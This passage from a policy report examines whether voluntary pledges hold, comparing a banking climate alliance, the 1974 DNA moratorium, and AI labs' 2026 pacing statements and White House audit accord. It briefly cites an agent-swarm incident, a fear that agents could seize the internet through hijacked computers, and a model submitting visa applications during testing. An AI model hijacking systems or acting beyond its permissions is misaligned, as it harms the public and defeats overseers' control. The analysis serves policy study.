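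Investors had expected the pledge to cost more than that. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026) found in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* that founding members' shares fell by an average of 2 per cent when they joined, while later joiners' shares did not react. A campaigner quoted in Mongabay's *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses* thought banks grew nervous because detailed transition plans were coming due. Those deadlines may have added to the pressure, but they can't explain why the American banks all left within the same 32 days.

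A common shock therefore explains how the collapse began, and a run may explain part of how it spread. The alliance might have survived as a smaller group of banks with little American business. Most members were still there in August 2025, and some defended the pledge in public. Bill Winters, the chief executive of Standard Chartered, said "shame on them" of banks that had gone quiet about the climate. But the remaining members voted to close the alliance, and nobody knows how many would have stayed if they had expected the others to.

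### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists kept a more demanding promise in 1974. They had just learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, and some feared they might create a dangerous germ by accident. That July, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the second would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

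The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into formal guidelines in June 1976. Berg later recalled that researchers everywhere had followed the moratorium, and historians have found no clear breach.

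Scientists in 1974 were competing hard to publish first, so a lack of rivalry can't explain why they waited, but several other differences from the AI pledges could.

| | DNA moratorium | AI pause pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About seven months, with a conference planned as the next step | Open-ended |
| What stops | Two kinds of experiment | Training or releasing a company's main product |
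| Reward for cheating | Scientific credit, which requires publication | A better model, which a company can use in secret |
| Outside support | NIH paid for much of the research | Investors pay for the research and expect returns |

Whether a pledge holds may depend most on how much someone can gain by secretly breaking it. A biologist could hide a forbidden experiment but gained little from it until a journal published it, which exposed the breach. An AI lab that secretly trains a stronger model, however, can use it to write code and speed up its own research long before anyone outside hears of it.

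The people with the best chance of winning the race also went first. The signatories of Berg's letter included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had led the development of the new technique, and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure. They resemble the large, well-informed player whose visible first move persuades the others. The scientists also relied on grants from agencies that took the letter seriously. NIH set up an advisory committee within months, as the letter had asked, so anyone who ignored the moratorium risked future funding.

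Researchers soon had commercial reasons to break the rules that followed. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, and several groups raced to copy the gene for insulin. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a bacterial carrier of DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They said they had believed it was approved. When they learned otherwise, they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The public learned of the breach only months later, from a report in *Science*. The rules were by then a condition of federal funding, but that did not prevent a breach from staying hidden for a while when the rewards were large.

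The moratorium is consistent with the coordination model, since scientists may have waited because they expected others to wait. But it is just as consistent with two other explanations, that people keep short promises that require little sacrifice, and that a funder's displeasure was enough to make the scientists wait. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a similar moratorium without the funder, or one that lasted for years.

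### How much these cases can settle

The evidence is weaker than the number of exits suggests. More than a dozen large banks left the climate alliance, but they were reacting to the same election and to one another, so they are closer to one case than to a dozen. The asset managers' group faced the same politics, so its suspension is not an independent test either. The DNA moratorium is a single success under unusual conditions. The AI pledges are only a few years old, and the same handful of companies signed most of them.

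Undetected breaches make the record look better than companies' actual conduct. If each of sixteen signatories had a 30 per cent chance of secretly breaking a promise, about five would do so on average. If outsiders had a one in four chance of detecting each breach, there would be a 29 per cent chance that they detected none. The scores based on public documents are biased in the opposite direction, since companies get no credit for anything they do without reporting it.

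The best-supported explanation so far is that promises hold when they are easy to keep. It fits the AI scores, the retreat from pausing and the banks' unchanged lending, and it does not conflict with the DNA moratorium. But it fits partly because it is so flexible, since almost any abandoned promise looks too hard to keep in hindsight. How hard a promise is to keep also often depends on how many others still keep it. In that case, this explanation and the coordination model describe the same event, but only the model explains why the promise became harder to keep.

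None of these cases is a clean example of the prediction that matters most for designing pledges, which is that fear alone can destroy a pledge that would otherwise have lasted. The laboratory experiments described earlier come closer, because the researchers set the payoffs and could see that some groups failed to cooperate when cooperation would have benefited them. For real pledges, the most useful evidence would be what each member expected before the first exit. If boards recorded how many rivals they thought would stay, and what they would do if one left, a later investigator could check whether members left when those expectations fell, even if they had no new problem of their own.

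## Assessing the September 2026 pacing statements and White House accord

In the autumn of 2026, frontier labs made promises in a group of statements about slowing down and in an accord about audits. The outcomes are not yet known, so an assessor can still record a forecast. The accord is much more likely to hold than the statements.

### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. His reasons for slowing down were the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the pace of AI progress, which he said had been "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one in the incident could be capable of taking over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

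He proposed three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives embedded evaluators continuing access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Labs in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

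Under Amodei's modest definition of pacing, labs would keep training models and making technical progress, but would take enough time to make each model safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. He expected progress to "still seem fast". His outline of the three steps contains no speed, date or capability level.

The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. According to Berkowitz, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Hassabis chairs Google DeepMind, but Koray Kavukcuoglu runs it, so even a firm promise from Hassabis might not have settled when Google releases its models.

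### What the accord requires

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic and Musk for xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers.

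| Layer | What each company should have |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and measures to stop models hacking other systems |
| Internal checking | A team that tests whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds |
| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls |
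| Board oversight | An independent committee that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company acts on them |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but it commits the signatories to them whether or not that happens.

In September the accord had no deadline, no enforcer and no penalty. None of its four layers concerns speed, so a lab could satisfy them all while developing models as fast as it can.

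*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines, which came on 3 December after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

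| | Endorsed | Promised | Done by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | By Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis | By nobody in September; in November Anthropic promised to delay pretraining | Anthropic's delay has begun |
| Embedded evaluators | By the same four, as part of Amodei's plan | By Anthropic and OpenAI | Both have started, OpenAI with narrower access |
| Controls and audits | By all six signatories | By all six signatories | The companies have set dates |

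### Has anything slowed down?

The public measurements show no slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 58 days after Amodei's essay. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the model scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous best was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. Epoch reported on 17 November that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2.

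METR measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. On 20 November it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set.

These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the statements, because labs had probably done much of the work on their November models before September. The interval between the essay and METR's report is also short, at ten weeks. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 55 per cent in that time, compared with about 24 per cent at half that pace. Progress comes in jumps when labs release new models, so one release could easily hide the difference.

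The September statements promised no measurable slowdown, so no measurement could have shown that a lab broke its word about speed. Anthropic's pretraining delay is the first commitment with a length outsiders can check. OpenAI paused in September out of internal caution, not as part of a joint slowdown.

### Applying the procedure

The next table gives a finding for each step, with the confidence level in brackets. The accord and the pacing statements have separate columns because a lab can keep one and ignore the other.

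| Step | White House accord | Pacing statements |
|---|---|---|
| Type of game | Most labs would probably comply even alone, until an audit demands a sacrifice (moderate) | Probably a prisoner's dilemma for at least one leading lab (low to moderate) |
| Tipping point | Holds over most of the plausible range (moderate) | Fails over the whole plausible range (high) |
| Public signals | Common deadlines make early compliance easy to see (high) | Shared worry is public, but intentions to slow down are not (high) |
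| Triggers and exits | Dated first steps, then vague duties (high) | None (high) |
| Large labs and outsiders | Outsiders matter little (moderate) | Outsiders and any one of the leaders could defeat it (moderate) |
| Detection and penalty | A missing auditor is easy to detect, a lenient one is not (moderate) | Nothing to detect or penalize (high) |

#### Type of game

A lab that hires an auditor spends some money and management time, but it loses few customers to rivals and may even gain some, since buyers and governments want reassurance. That makes the first steps of the accord easy to take whatever the other five labs do. But if an auditor says that a profitable model isn't ready for release, keeping the accord means holding it back while rivals sell theirs. The lab's decision may well depend on whether those rivals are under similar restraint.

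Pacing depends heavily on how likely a lab thinks it is that racing will end in a disaster that destroys its own business. The earlier illustration of Fudenberg and Koh's model had cutoffs of 5 and 20 per cent a year. Amodei's main reason for slowing down is that AI now speeds up its own development, which changes those cutoffs. Suppose development becomes twice as fast, doubling both a lab's gain from racing and the damage from a rival's racing, while safety research does not speed up. The cutoffs then rise to 15 and 60 per cent.

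| Hazard a lab expects from racing, per year | Original speed | Development twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Only racing | Only racing |
| 10% | Coordination game | Only racing |
| 30% | Only pacing | Coordination game |

Faster development therefore makes pacing harder to sustain unless the labs also believe that the hazard has risen. At the lower cutoff, they would have to believe it had tripled. If safety research also doubled in speed, the cutoffs would be 10 and 40 per cent, and the hazard would still have to double.

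Amodei believes that the danger has grown. But the harm he describes would fall mostly on other people, and in the model a firm slows down only to protect its own profits. If an attack caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, lawsuits might ruin the lab responsible or the government might shut it down, but the lab might also survive. Nobody outside the companies knows how the four leaders weigh harm to others against their own companies' losses, so this finding deserves the least confidence of the six.

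#### Tipping point

Even if the labs are in a coordination game, the pacing statements are too weak to hold. Under the method used earlier for six labs, a pledge holds only if the loss from abandoning it (*c*) is a large enough share of the loss from still keeping it when it collapses (*b*).

| Pledge | Departures that end it | *c*/*b* must be above |
|---|---|---|
| Accord, six labs | 5 | 0.17 |
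| Accord, six labs | 3 | 0.5 |
| Pacing, four labs | 2 | 0.5 |
| Pacing, four labs | 1 | 0.75 |

Nobody has measured *c*/*b* for either, but rough ranges are enough for most of the conclusions. A lab that kept the accord after its rivals dropped it would have paid for an auditor and faced some awkward findings, so *b* is small. The first company to leave would embarrass a president who had called the accord morally binding. A range of 0.3 to 1 seems reasonable for the accord's *c*/*b*. Above 0.5, the accord holds whether three or five labs must leave to end it. At 0.3, it holds if the number is five but not if it is three.

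For pacing, *b* could be a lab's position at the frontier, and *c* is close to zero because a lab that speeds up breaks no promise and can say that its progress is still careful. If *c*/*b* is between 0 and 0.2, pacing fails in both rows. The labs could raise *c*/*b* by making a real promise with a penalty for breaking it. At 0.6, for example, joint pacing would survive if it took two departures to end it, but would still fail if it took only one.

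#### Public signals

The endorsements created more common knowledge than the employees' statement in July, because these speakers could direct or at least influence their companies. All four spoke in public on the same day, so each knew that the others had seen the replies. A lab that proposes a joint limit can now cite what its rivals' leaders said in public.

But rivals learn little from a lab's endorsement if the lab would have given it whether or not it meant to slow down. Suppose a lab will slow down only if it is 75 per cent sure that all three rivals will too. If it treats their decisions as independent, each rival must look about 91 per cent likely to slow down. Before the essay, the lab puts that chance at 50 per cent for each rival. It thinks that a rival that means to slow down would endorse the essay nine times in ten, and that a rival that doesn't would endorse it six times in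 ten. An endorsement then raises its estimate for that rival only to 60 per cent. Even if all three endorse the essay, the lab would put the chance that all three will slow down at about 22 per cent.

An act that requires a real sacrifice is much more persuasive than a statement. Suppose half of the labs that mean to slow down would postpone a finished model, and one in twenty of the others would. A rival that postpones one then looks 91 per cent likely to slow, and three such delays would be just enough to persuade another lab to slow too. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why four friendly posts could leave every lab still racing.

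Most public signals after 12 September suggested that AI companies were moving quickly. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that, on the day of the accord, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more autonomous. Anthropic's record score followed in November. The score may be consistent with Amodei's definition of pacing, but a rival deciding whether to hold back could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had asked everyone to slow down and then moved ahead.

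The December deadlines are a better signal because all six companies have to act by the same dates. This lets the public compare the companies, and one that names an auditor on time doesn't seem to be reacting to a crisis.

#### Triggers and exits

The accord has a small advantage over the companies' own policies because it contains no clause about rivals. A signatory can't cite an agreed condition that excuses it when another lab ignores its auditor. But the duties after January are so loose that a signatory hardly needs an excuse. Each company writes its own minimum standards, and the accord specifies no capability level at which they must become stricter and no result that would stop a release.

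The pacing statements have no triggers or exits. Amodei moved closer to triggers in November by proposing legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human researchers. Such a limit would need a definition that labs can apply before they reach it, and the history of Anthropic's own thresholds suggests this will be difficult.

#### Large labs and outsiders

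The accord depends on some signatories more than others. The public would lose little protection if Nvidia left, because it mainly sells chips to the labs that build the strongest models, but if OpenAI or Anthropic left, the accord would no longer cover one of the two most capable public models. Whether those two companies stay therefore matters more than the total number of signatories.

Developers outside the accord barely affect a lab's reason to have an auditor, but they matter far more to pacing, because the American lead over China limits how long the labs could slow down on their own. Google also has unusual influence over pacing because it is large enough to overtake a lab that slows down, and its releases have reportedly been getting faster. A definite commitment from Google would therefore probably reassure the other leading labs more than another essay from Anthropic would.

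#### Detection and penalty

Duball reported the next day, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that the White House had announced no way of enforcing the accord. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but did not name the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading claims by companies.

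A possible enforcer appeared within a week. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman would lead a body called the Super Intelligence Force. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force then told labs to report incidents and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The December deadlines show that the task force has influence, but it has no published penalty for a company that misses them.

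It will be easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but much harder to see whether the auditor is any good. Each company hires its own, and auditors in Gujarat reported false emissions readings under the same arrangement. A government check on the auditors would help. The natural body to do it is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the center checked the auditors under that arrangement, the administration that brokered the accord would also help judge whether it works.

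Lawsuits may be a more serious penalty than anything in the accord. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and Duball notes that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If a company ignored an audit report, the report could become evidence against the company. That would increase the legal risk of breaking a commitment, but it also gives companies a reason to prefer auditors who write little down.

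### The case for taking the promises seriously

Supporters can argue that the September statements gave the labs a focal point, an outcome that people settle on because it stands out. Before 12 September, a lab that wanted to slow down had no shared plan to refer to. Afterwards it had three named steps that its main rivals had broadly approved, and labs began carrying out the first within weeks.

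The accord is also a plausible first step towards law. Its text mentions later laws or regulations, and both Amodei and Zuckerberg called it "a start". Amodei's November outline for legislation includes testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and risk assessments, so Congress could turn much of the accord into legal duties without inventing a new system. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" but thinks important questions remain open. Support from people who distrust regulation could matter if the measures reach a vote.

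The accord could also support pacing, which needs verification that audits can partly provide. Working controls, outside evaluators and boards that read the reports would make six companies much better prepared to verify a pacing limit. The accord gained deadlines nine weeks after the signing, which is modest evidence that it can become more demanding.

### The case that it is mostly talk

The timing of the endorsements is one reason for scepticism. They came 52 days before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Doing so in a social media post took very little effort.

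Sceptics disagree about what the labs wanted, though. On 12 September, David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. Others see the accord as a substitute for rules. Duball calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes, and quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who says that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race can reduce the risks.

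These suspicions lead to opposite predictions. A lab that wants to capture regulation will lobby for a federal law that smaller competitors would struggle to meet, while a lab that wants to avoid regulation will tell Congress that the accord has made a law unnecessary. Some signatories may be doing the first and others the second. Sacks has also changed his own test. In September he asked for voluntary pacing, but Basu reports that he welcomed the accord, which contains none, as companies "accepting responsibility".

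On the evidence so far, the favourable reading is more convincing on audits and the sceptical one on speed. OpenAI and Anthropic have let evaluators in despite some inconvenience and loss of secrecy, which is hard to explain if the promises were only talk. Apart from Anthropic's delay, no lab has publicly slowed down for the joint effort that the four leaders endorsed. The delay counts against the charge that Amodei was insincere, though a few weeks is a small sacrifice for a company trying to influence legislation.

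### What to watch in 2027

| When | Sign that the promises are holding | Sign that they are unravelling |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | All six companies name an auditor and describe its access | Several miss the date, or name an auditor but keep its terms secret |
| January 2027 | Another leading lab matches Anthropic's delay, or offers to if a third joins | Anthropic resumes and no rival has waited |
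| 31 January 2027 | Companies publish their minimum standards, and the board committees have met | The standards stay private, or the meetings slip |
| February 2027 | The task force's 120 days end with clear rules on incident reports | The period ends with no rules, or with exceptions for favoured companies |
| First serious audit finding | The company delays or changes a model and says why | It releases the model anyway, replaces the auditor or narrows its access |
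| First open breach by a signatory | The others repeat their commitments and keep their auditors | They cite the breach when loosening their own controls |
| When Congress considers a bill | Signatories support binding versions of what they signed | They argue that the accord makes a law unnecessary |
| Through the year | METR's doubling time lengthens across several labs' models, and the labs can point to decisions that caused it | Doubling stays near 3.6 months or gets faster while leaders still endorse pacing |

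The last row needs careful interpretation because progress could slow for reasons unrelated to any pledge, such as a shortage of chips or money. A lab that wants credit for restraint should announce beforehand what it will hold back and for how long.

A single missed deadline would also mean little. If each of the six companies independently had a 10 per cent chance of missing a date through ordinary delay, at least one would miss it 47 per cent of the time, but three or more would do so less than 2 per cent of the time. It would therefore be a real warning if three companies had no auditor on 1 January, especially if OpenAI or Anthropic were among them or if the late companies cited one another's delays to explain their own.
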